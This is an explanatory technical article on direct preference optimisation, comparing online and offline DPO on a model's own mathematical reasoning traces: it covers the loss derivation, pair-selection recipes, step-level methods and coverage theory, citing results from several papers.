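# Online DPO on a model's own reasoning traces: how pairs are built, how training drifts, and how it compares with offline DPO

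## DPO, reasoning traces and what "online" means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked better than the other. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO needs only the pairs, while the older method first trains a separate network to score answers and then runs reinforcement learning against the scores.

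The original form of DPO trains on pairs of answers collected before training begins. In online DPO, the model writes both answers during training, and a checking program, a learned judge or the model itself marks them. Human raters are too slow and expensive to mark answers at every training step, so online DPO depends on automatic marking. Mathematics problems with known answers suit it well.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training. A preference pair consists of two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

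### From a reward to a loss

Suppose every answer y to a prompt x had a numerical reward r(x, y). Simply pushing the expected reward as high as possible tends to go wrong. A learned reward is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training:

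maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers y that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy shifts toward answers that are improbable under the reference. β (beta) is the penalty per unit of divergence.

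The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Written in terms of π_opt, the objective is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

The optimal policy is proportional to reference × exp(reward/β). It reweights the answers that the reference already gives, so an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. The strength of the reweighting depends heavily on β. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the reference solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises the success rate above 99%. At β = 1, it multiplies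 the odds by about 2.7, and the success rate stays below 3%.

Computing π_opt directly is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by rearranging the solution so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as

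P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a reward gap of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference matters, and the term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Put the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, look for the parameters that make the observed marks most probable, and the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r follows:

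loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets serves as an implicit reward, which is how DPO manages without a separate scoring network.

Roitman's (2026) textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* computes the DPO loss for one pair at β = 0.1. The chosen answer has a log-probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference, and the rejected answer has −12.8 and −12.5. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03 for the rejected one. The gap is 0.11, which gives σ(0.11) = 0.527 and a loss of 0.64. A policy identical to its reference has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every pair, so training has barely begun to separate these two answers.

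In that example the policy still gives the rejected answer about twelve times the probability of the chosen one. The loss compares how far each probability has moved from its value under the reference, not the probabilities themselves. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the difference between the two log-ratios would have to grow from 1.1 to about 22.5. At β = 0.01 it would have to reach about 225, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

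DPO's derivation assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which fits mathematics badly. Under that model the better answer sometimes loses, but a program that checks final answers against a key should never prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The model can produce such consistent preferences only if the reward gap is infinite. On these pairs the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and β slows the policy's movement but doesn't set a point where it stops.

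### Reasoning traces and how they get their marks

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about a mathematics problem and put its final answer in a box, where a program can find it.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 2,000-token trace therefore enters the DPO loss as one number, the sum of 2,000 terms. Roitman explains that the same factor scales the update for every token in both answers, and that this factor is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round. The update pushes up the probability of the whole chosen trace, including any mistakes, and pushes down the probability of the whole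 rejected trace, including any sound steps.

A verifier is a program that checks the final answer against a known correct one. Lanchantin and colleagues used an open-source toolkit, Math-Verify, because an exact text match would treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They left out problems that ask for a proof, which answer matching cannot easily check, and multiple-choice problems, where a guess can be correct. They also dropped synthetic problems, whose answer keys may be wrong, leaving 261,440 problems. This kind of verifier does not examine the steps, so a trace that reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning (a false-positive trace) still gets a reward of 1.

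Requests without a single right answer need a different judge. One option is a reward model, a network that scores each answer and is usually trained on human comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry formula. Another is to ask a general language model which answer is better. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, did this with Google's PaLM 2-L, showing it each pair in both orders because the order affected its choice. Its choices matched those of human raters 69% to 73% of the time on three tasks. Both kinds of learned judge can make consistent errors that a policy may learn to exploit. Practice varies on which marked rollouts to pair, whichever judge is used.

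The main alternative to DPO for training on a model's own traces is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), it became popular for its efficiency and after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of that answer. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty in the loss keeps the policy near a reference, although *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, each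 gets zero and the question contributes no reward signal. DPO with a verifier has the same limitation, since it needs one right and one wrong answer to make a pair.

### Two questions inside the word "offline"

Papers use "offline" both for data from a different model and for data the model generated itself before training. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) describes offline data as usually coming from a different model, while *DeepSeekMath* applies the word to samples from the model that training starts from. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, is a recent example of the second kind. The starting model makes several attempts at each task, and the two best and two worst attempts give four pairs. DPO then runs on about 21,000 of these pairs. The method is offline because no further sampling happens during training, even though the model wrote all of its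 own training data.

Which model wrote the answers and when it wrote them are separate questions. Guo and colleagues make a related distinction between two gaps between the data and the policy. An initial gap exists if a different model wrote the data, and a gradual gap opens during training because the policy changes and the data do not. By their definition, even pairs from the starting model become off-policy (written by something other than the current policy) once the first update changes the weights.

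Guo and colleagues measured the initial gap and found that GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower probability to summaries by PaLM 2-S than to its own. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, the original DPO recipe narrows this gap by first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, but this does not address the gradual gap.

The timing of sampling matters mostly when the policy being trained generates the answers, because a fixed outside model's answers have the same distribution whenever they are sampled. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this timing with a single number, s. They keep two copies of the model, a trainer and a generator that produces the rollouts, and copy the trainer's weights into the generator every s training steps. Online DPO has s = 1, and offline DPO has s = ∞, meaning the generator is never updated.

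| Form of DPO | Who writes the answers | When | Interval s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, outside data | Another model, or people | Once, before training | ∞ |
| Offline, self-written data | The starting policy | Once, before training | ∞ |
| Iterative | The latest model at the start of a round | Before each round | One whole round |
| Semi-online | A recent copy of the policy | Every s steps | Above 1, such as 5, 10 or 100 |
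| Online | The current policy | Every step | 1 |

In iterative DPO, each round normally covers the whole set of prompts. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common version that begins by fitting a separate preference model to existing pairs and ends with standard DPO on newly sampled answers. Iterative and semi-online DPO differ by degree. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, one pass through the prompts took only 32 steps, so s = 100 meant about three passes between refreshes, longer than a typical iterative round. The terminology is also unsettled. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note that methods which collect data in batches are strictly "only partially online", but call the batched method they analyse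 on-policy DPO. When two papers conflict about "online" training, it is useful to check the value of s in each.

A larger s lets the generator produce all the answers for the next s steps in parallel while the trainer works, so neither has to wait for the other at every step.

Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO. At each step the policy writes two or more answers to a prompt, the judge grades them, and the trainer updates the policy on the resulting pair. The policy's parameters therefore affect which answers are sampled as well as the loss on those answers. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect on sampling when they compute the gradient, treating each new pair as fixed data.

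Whether the reference model is updated during training is a separate setting. In their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed for offline DPO and updated it with the generator for semi-online and online DPO. They kept it fixed in all their instruction-following runs. They used β = 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for instruction following, so the two sets of runs differ in how strongly they penalized the policy for departing from the reference as well as in task.

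### Three things that can drift

"Drift" also has several meanings in this literature. It can mean the policy's distance from its reference, a mismatch between the training data and the current policy, or a mismatch between the labels and what the developers wanted.

The distance from the reference is the KL divergence in the original objective. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so trainers estimate it from samples. *DeepSeekMath* takes the ratio u of reference probability to policy probability at each token and averages u − log u − 1, which is never negative. A policy has to move away from its reference to learn anything, but moving too far can do harm. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models of three sizes with offline DPO at seven values of β. As the distance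 grew, GPT-4's preference for the models' summaries rose and then fell. Runs with a small β, which constrains the policy only weakly, did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. This pattern, in which the measured objective keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls, is usually called over-optimisation.

A mismatch between data and policy arises when the policy learns from answers it would no longer write. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains that the policy trains on the reference model's outputs but has to continue from its own when used. With self-written offline data, the reference model wrote the answers, so this mismatch is nearly the same as the policy's distance from the reference, which may be why authors often conflate the two. In online DPO the two differ, because every pair comes from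 the current policy and the mismatch stays near zero however far the policy moves from the reference.

There are theoretical reasons to expect fresh samples to help, but training on pairs that closely match the policy's own outputs doesn't guarantee better results. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) calls the policy's own pairs "in-domain" and other models' pairs "out-of-domain". In its experiments, Zephyr-7B improved when trained on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a quite different model. The paper concludes that the mismatch between the pairs and the policy is not the only factor in how well training works, and perhaps not the main one.

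The labels can diverge from what the developers wanted even when the data match the policy perfectly. A reward model is trained on one collection of answers, but the policy's answers look less and less like that collection as training continues. Guo and colleagues point out that online sampling does not fix this problem. It may even make the problem worse, because the policy keeps learning from the reward model's labels on its newest answers, including the wrong labels. *CroCo* (2026) gives this explanation for an online DPO run that stayed close to its starting score while offline DPO with the same reward model improved, though one comparison cannot rule out other causes. A verifier with a correct answer key avoids this problem because the right answers do not change during training. The share of passing traces that contain sound reasoning can still change, but the verifier's score does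 not measure this.

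## How training pairs are built from the model's own answers

The DPO loss works on any two answers to the same prompt, so what a model learns from it depends heavily on which pairs the trainer chooses. For mathematics problems with an answer key, trainers usually sample several answers to each problem and pair a correct one with a wrong one. Recipes differ mainly in how many answers they sample, which two they pick, and whether they compare whole answers or single steps.

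### One training step

In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, one step of online or semi-online DPO goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of problems from the training set.
2. The generator writes N rollouts for each problem.
3. The verifier marks each rollout as correct or incorrect.
4. Split each problem's rollouts into a correct set and an incorrect set.
5. If either set is empty, skip the problem for this step. Otherwise draw one rollout at random from the correct set (the chosen answer) and one at random from the incorrect set (the rejected answer).
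6. Compute the DPO loss on the pairs and update the trainer's weights once.
7. After every s updates, copy the trainer's weights into the generator. If the recipe uses a moving reference model, copy them there too.

The rollouts in step 2 were sampled at temperature 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's next-token probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. At 1, with no other restriction on sampling, the rollouts follow the policy's own distribution.

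Suppose N = 8 and the verifier accepts rollouts 2, 5 and 7 for a problem. It rejects the other five, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs. The random draw might pick rollout 5 as the chosen answer and rollout 3 as the rejected one. The update uses those two and discards the other six. If the problem comes up again later, the policy will have changed and will generate eight new rollouts. If all eight rollouts for another problem in the same batch are correct, that problem contributes nothing to the update.

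GRPO would have trained on all eight rollouts, whereas online DPO keeps only two. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the other six looks wasteful, but point out that it saves memory because the trainer processes only two answers per problem. Sampling takes the same compute either way. The discarded rollouts are still useful because sampling more answers makes a problem more likely to yield a pair.

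### Which problems yield a pair

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All N rollouts are correct with probability p^N and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Success rate p | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 15% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 57% | 96% |
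| 0.50 | 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 34% | 79% |

With eight rollouts, moderately difficult problems almost always give a pair, but very easy or very hard ones usually don't. With two rollouts, at least half of the problems give no pair, whatever their difficulty.

Lanchantin and colleagues report that their runs skipped roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. To make up for this, they used twice as many mathematics prompts in one run that mixed mathematics with general instructions. Their starting model solved about 34% of held-out problems from the same source. If every training problem had that success rate, eight rollouts would fail to give a pair only about 4% of the time. Because roughly half were skipped, many problems must have success rates close to 0 or 1 rather than near the average.

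The set of usable problems changes as the model improves. Suppose three problems have success rates of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. With N = 8, they yield a pair 15%, 99% and 83% of the time, or about 1.97 pairs per pass over the three. If training raises the success rates to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.95, the yields become 57%, 83% and 34%. The total falls slightly, to 1.74 pairs per pass, and the hardest problem now supplies about a third of the pairs, up from less than a tenth. Online DPO therefore has a kind of automatic curriculum, in which problems drop out as the policy masters them and others come in when it first begins to solve them. A fixed set of pairs doesn't adjust in this way, and keeps training the model on mistakes it may have stopped making.

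The policy gets no training on problems it never solves, and a training set that is too easy runs out of pairs. The effective batch also shrinks as more problems drop out, which makes each update noisier unless the trainer draws more problems.

The content of the pairs also changes with p. When p is small, the chosen answer is a rare success and the rejected one is typical of what the policy writes, whereas when p is close to 1, the chosen answer is typical and the rejected one is a rare mistake. Each usable problem still contributes a single pair, so a problem with one correct answer in eight carries as much weight in the batch as a problem with four.

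### Two answers and a judge

Building a pair with a verifier requires one answer that passes and one that fails, but a judge that compares answers can rank any two. In the online AI feedback method of Guo and colleagues, an early fully online form of DPO, a larger language model picked the better of two newly sampled answers at every step. Every prompt therefore produced a training pair, although the judge had to pick a winner even when both answers were bad.

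They tested the method on summarising forum posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue, not on reasoning. Human raters compared the best online model with the best offline one on each task. On summarisation, they preferred the online model 64% of the time and the offline model 8% of the time, and called the rest ties. The split was 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness. According to an automatic judge, the offline summarisation run also got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while the online run kept improving. However, the offline models had trained on existing human preferences over other models' answers. The two setups therefore differed in which model wrote the answers, where the labels came from, and whether the data was collected before or during training, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

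Researchers can change a prompted judge's labels by editing its instructions, whereas they would normally have to retrain a reward model. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer shorter answers, the average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the answers were still better than before DPO.

Later work criticised both the number of answers and the loss. *TS-Align* (2024) points out that online AI feedback ranks only two answers per prompt, whereas a reward model can score many and pick out a pair with a wide gap in scores. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that DPO and similar losses, which come from offline training, had not been properly adapted for online use. Instead of using pairs, it has the judge score each of several answers, and training raises the likelihood of each answer according to a weight computed from its score.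 The objective also keeps the policy close to both the reference model and the policy that wrote the current samples.

### Choosing which answers to pair

When the model generates more than two answers to a problem, the recipe needs a rule for choosing which ones to pair. A verifier gives all correct answers one reward and all wrong answers another, so Lanchantin and colleagues draw one of each at random. The draw does not favour clean derivations over messy ones, or nearly correct answers over nonsensical ones.

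Some recipes choose pairs by a property of the text. *SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) paired each correct solution with the wrong solution that differed from it most, measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other), and used each solution only once. The smaller set therefore limits the number of pairs, so a problem with 50 right and 50 wrong answers can give 50 pairs, while one with 2 right and 98 wrong can give only 2. This shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty even more than the yield formula implies.

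A reward model gives graded scores, and the common rule is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues did this in their instruction-following runs because it is simple and stable. If the scorer rates individual steps, the step scores must first be combined into one score per answer. The lowest step score is a natural choice for mathematics, where one invalid step can ruin a derivation. The policy may still learn to exploit a step scorer, as it may any other learned judge.

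*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the choice of pair matters. In its offline experiments, 16 different models answered each prompt, and a reward model sorted the answers into a good group and a bad group of up to eight each. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, DPO on a random good answer and a random bad one averaged 46.5 on mathematics benchmarks, while pairing the best answer with the worst averaged 51.1. With a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the averages were 52.8 and 59.4. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 21.4 under both rules. The answers came from outside models and the labels from a reward model, so the result may not carry over to online training with a verifier, where every pair has the same score gap of 1 and scores can't be used to choose between pairs.

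### Using every pair

The other option is to avoid choosing. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a loss, which they called GroupDPO, that averages the DPO loss over all combinations of a correct and an incorrect answer:

loss = (1 / (n_c · n_r)) · Σ_i Σ_j DPO loss(chosen answer i, rejected answer j)

Here n_c and n_r are the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. In the earlier example with three correct answers out of eight, the loss would average 15 terms. The group loss did not substantially change performance compared with using a single random pair. Adding a GRPO term to the group loss made no substantial difference either.

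Leng and colleagues, who independently used the same name, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base online on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Training on one random pair per problem gave an average score of 45.7 over six benchmarks, while four methods that used all eight rollouts gave 46.6 to 47.6. All of these runs added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which directly raises the probability of the correct answers. Without that term, single pairs scored 43.5 and the group methods scored 44.1 to 46.6.

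In Leng and colleagues' runs with the NLL term, the group loss that averages over all pairs, which is the one Lanchantin and colleagues tested, scored 46.6. This is 0.9 points above single pairs, and almost all of the improvement comes from a 5.6-point gain on one benchmark, AMC23. The group loss scored lower than single pairs on two of the other five. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems, and Lanchantin and colleagues reported a standard error of about five points on it in their own runs. Leng and colleagues also reported only the best checkpoint for each method, without error bars. The other group losses gained 1.6 to 1.9 points, so there may be a real but small benefit, and the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

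There is a statistical reason to expect some improvement. Leng and colleagues note that if the trainer picks a pair at random, the average of its gradient over all possible picks is exactly the all-pairs gradient. Averaging therefore leaves the expected update the same and removes the noise that comes from the pick:

variance of single-pair gradient = variance of all-pairs gradient + average squared difference between the two

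The last term can't be negative, so the all-pairs gradient is never noisier. But using all pairs removes only the noise from picking among existing rollouts. The gradient still varies with which problems are in the batch and which eight rollouts the policy generated. The 15 pairs in the example also reuse the same eight answers, so they carry much less information than 15 independent pairs would.

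The group losses looked much stronger in the offline experiments, where they raised the mathematics average of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model from 46.5 to between 51.1 and 52.6. The best-against-worst rule reached 51.1 with only two answers, so choosing a better pair was enough to get most of that improvement. Results also improved as the group grew from two to eight answers and then levelled off.

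Training on groups takes more memory, because a straightforward implementation keeps the intermediate results for every answer until the update. Processing the pairs one at a time avoids this, but four correct and four wrong answers make 16 pairs, so the trainer would process 32 answers when only eight are different. Leng and colleagues instead run all eight answers through the model once without storing the intermediate results, then calculate how strongly the loss pushes each answer up or down. The trainer then processes each answer separately with its own fixed weight. This requires an additional pass through the model, but it gives the same gradient as the full group loss, and memory use hardly depends on the size of the group.

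### Rounds, human solutions and temperature

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) developed an influential method for building pairs in rounds, described in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Earlier forms of iterative DPO had worked well for general instructions, but on reasoning tasks they brought moderate gains at best and sometimes made the model worse. Pang and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems with about 7,500 in its training set.

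In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, or about 225,000 in all. Solutions whose final answer matched the answer key went into a winning set, and the rest went into a losing set. The recipe then made ten pairs per problem by going through both sets in parallel, returning to the start of a set when it ran out. If a problem had four winning solutions and 26 losing ones, for example, the ten pairs would use ten different losing solutions, while two of the winning solutions would appear three times and the other two twice. After overlong examples were removed, each round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

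Training on these pairs used the DPO loss plus an NLL term on the winning solution, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. The trained model then generated the solutions for the next round. Accuracy rose in each of the four rounds, with smaller gains towards the end. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round helped less than running a second round with fresh solutions.

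Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to each problem's winning set, so the set was never empty. This removes the (1 − p)^N term from the yield formula. With 30 rollouts, a problem with p = 0.02 would give pairs only 45% of the time without the human solution, but practically always gives them with it. The model can then learn from problems it has never solved. The disadvantage is that the human solution is not a sample from the policy, which may give it a low probability, so the model wrote only the losing answer in these pairs.

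Wrong answers are hard to find on easy problems. Pang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two, hoping to get enough incorrect solutions from the improved model. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 30 rollouts have a 79% chance of including at least one mistake. If the higher temperature lowers its success rate to 85%, that chance rises to 99%. But the mistakes may be less useful, because the model would hardly ever make some of them at the temperature people normally use, and making those even rarer changes little.

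### Pairs for single steps

All of these recipes compare whole answers, so the update also lowers the probability of the correct steps in a rejected solution. Deciding which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame for its outcome is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as solutions get longer. A model with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes 20 steps without one only 36% of the time, and most of the text in its failed attempts may be correct.

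Step-level methods deal with this by comparing two continuations of the same partial solution. The shared steps effectively become part of the prompt. They add the same terms to the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so those terms cancel in the DPO loss and the steps receive no gradient. Finding the right place to split is hard because the verifier checks only final answers.

Self-Explore, a method from Hwang and colleagues, uses the model itself to find the first wrong step in a rejected solution. It starts with up to 100 sampled solutions per problem and forms pairs of whole answers by edit distance. It then samples four continuations from each step of the rejected solution in turn. The first step after which all four continuations fail counts as the first wrong step, or "first pit". The new prompt is the problem plus every step before the pit. The rejected text is the pit alone, and the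 chosen text is a complete correct continuation sampled from just before it. If every step leads to a correct answer at least once, the method discards the solution.

With DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, training on pairs of whole answers gave 74.8% on GSM8K and 34.9% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Training on step-level pairs gave 78.5% and 37.7%. The scores fell to 75.9% and 36.8% when the rejected text included everything from the pit onwards, not just the pit. They fell to 75.7% and 35.8% when the chosen text was only the next correct step, not the whole continuation, so comparing single steps kept less than a third of the improvement over whole-answer pairs on each benchmark.

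The search can mark a valid step as the "first wrong step", or pit. If the model reaches the right answer from a step 20% of the time, all four continuations fail 41% of the time, and the search marks the step as a pit even if it is valid. More continuations make this less likely, and with 32 of them the average position of the pit on MATH moved from 1.86 to 3.13. However, this did not improve the trained models. In tests on Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH was 17.5% with four continuations and 17.1% with 32. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it may be good to discourage a step from which the model rarely succeeds, whether or not the step is correct. On this reading, the labels measure how likely this particular model is to succeed from a step, rather than whether the step is logically valid.

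The choice of model for the continuations also affected accuracy. In a smaller test on GSM8K, Mistral-7B reached 68.5% with pairs built from its own continuations. It reached only 66.8% with continuations from DeepSeek-Math, which is better at these problems, about the same as with pairs of whole answers. It reached 69.1% when GPT-4 located the errors directly and wrote the corrections. Hwang and colleagues think that Mistral learns more easily from text close to its own.

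The search requires additional sampling. Suppose an online step has 64 problems with eight rollouts each, for a total of 512 rollouts. If half of the problems give a pair, each rejected answer has ten steps, and each step gets four continuations, a full search needs 32 × 10 × 4 = 1,280 continuations. These are about half as long as a full answer on average, so the search could more than double the text the generator has to produce. Self-Explore ran the search only once, because it built all its pairs before DPO training began.

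*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) builds each pair from two single reasoning steps. Given a problem and a series of correct steps, the loss raises the probability of a correct next step and lowers that of an incorrect one. About 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps were enough to raise the MATH accuracy of models with more than 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 percentage points. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K, ahead of GPT-4-1106 and Claude 3 Opus at the time. Lai and colleagues also found that steps generated by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4. Like Hwang and colleagues, they explained this by saying that text the model didn't generate lies outside its distribution.

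Step-DPO needs only a few pairs because each one is precise, but Xu, Mao and colleagues objected in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that it relies heavily on people or GPT-4 to find the errors. That is practical for 10,000 pairs made in advance, but an online run would have to call the stronger model at every training step.

**Tree search.** *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of partial solutions, in which each branch adds one step. The search repeatedly moves down the tree, favouring steps that have led to good results but also exploring some it has rarely tried. When it reaches the end of a solution, it uses the result to update the estimated value of every step on the path. The estimates combine the correctness of the final answer (1 if correct, −1 if wrong) with the model's own confidence that the reasoning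 so far is right.

At each depth of the finished tree, the highest-valued and lowest-valued next steps from one partial solution form a pair, so a tree ten steps deep gives ten pairs. Because the values are noisy, the loss treats each label as uncertain and weights it by how often the search visited the two steps. If the search visited the chosen step 30 times and the rejected one 10 times, the label gets a weight of 75% and the reversed label gets 25%. After each round of DPO, the updated policy builds new trees, so the method is iterative, unlike Self-Explore.

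Xie and colleagues compared it with pairs of whole answers from the current policy, using a similar sampling budget. All models started from the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

| Accuracy (%) | Before DPO | Whole-answer pairs | Tree-search pairs | Tree search with reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 | 34.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 60.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 | – |
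| CommonsenseQA | 54.1 | 63.1 | 74.8 | – |

Step pairs and whole-answer pairs performed about equally on mathematics. The headline results of 81.8% and 34.7% come from runs in which the search also had access to the dataset's solutions, which raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81% to 98%. On MATH, the better labels raised accuracy by 2.5 points, while using step pairs instead of whole-answer pairs lowered it by 0.7. Step pairs had their clearest advantage on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Assigning credit to individual steps helps only if the credit is accurate, and a finer search does not by itself improve the labels.

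### Later step-level methods

Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, also labelled steps automatically by tree search. *CPL* (2024) argues for searching broadly, because methods that repair the first error, such as Self-Explore and Step-DPO, may have more accurate labels but cover only a small part of the space of possible solutions. CPL also weights pairs using each step's advantage, which is how much the step raises the expected result compared with the average continuation. Plain DPO weights all pairs equally, even though the difference in advantage is large for some and close to zero for others.

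Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make step labels easier to produce or to concentrate on fewer steps. Full-Step-DPO trains a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps, on data the language model generates itself, so neither people nor GPT-4 have to find the errors. Its loss uses the scores of all the steps in a solution instead of only the first wrong one. By February 2026, Step-DPO was a baseline in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, which trained a process reward model on 3,600 solutions to supply step labels based on at least eight sampled completions per step. Once trained, a process reward model can score new answers without sampling more completions. Like any reward model, though, it can become less reliable as the policy changes.

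*GPO* (2025) concentrates on the critical steps of a solution. Its DPO version beat plain DPO in all seven reported comparisons, by between 1 and 7 points. In the two largest gains, the score rose from 20.00 to 26.67, which would be two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. *GPO* also proves that, for step-level DPO in general, if the reference model writes both continuations and the one with the higher advantage wins, the best policy under the DPO loss is also the best under a form of weighted imitation. In that form, the model learns to repeat the reference model's steps, each weighted by exp(advantage/β). A small β concentrates the learning on the few steps that make a large difference to the outcome.

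The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how step-level pairs spread from mathematics to agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking a series of actions. One method it covers, CausalFlow, finds which step caused an attempt to fail by changing individual steps. It then pairs the faulty step with a validated correction.

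## What theory says about fresh samples and a moving reference

A preference pair is informative mainly about answers like the two it contains, so the usefulness of a set of pairs depends on which answers the sampling model tends to write. Theorists use the term coverage for how often a sampling model produces the answers that matter. Most proofs about online and offline preference training depend on coverage.

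### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a strict definition. A sampling model μ covers a policy π with constant C if

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and every answer y

If the best policy gives a certain solution half the time and the sampling model gives it once in a hundred attempts, C is at least 50. A value close to 1 means the sampling model writes good answers about as often as the best policy does.

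Offline DPO is vulnerable to poor coverage because its loss involves only the answers in the data. Suppose a problem has three possible answers and the pairs contain only the first two. The loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, so a policy that gives the third answer 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that gives it 99%.

Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the reference model covers every possible policy. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward needs coverage only of policies near the reference. It samples from the policy during training, so it can measure the KL penalty directly and keep the policy close to the reference.

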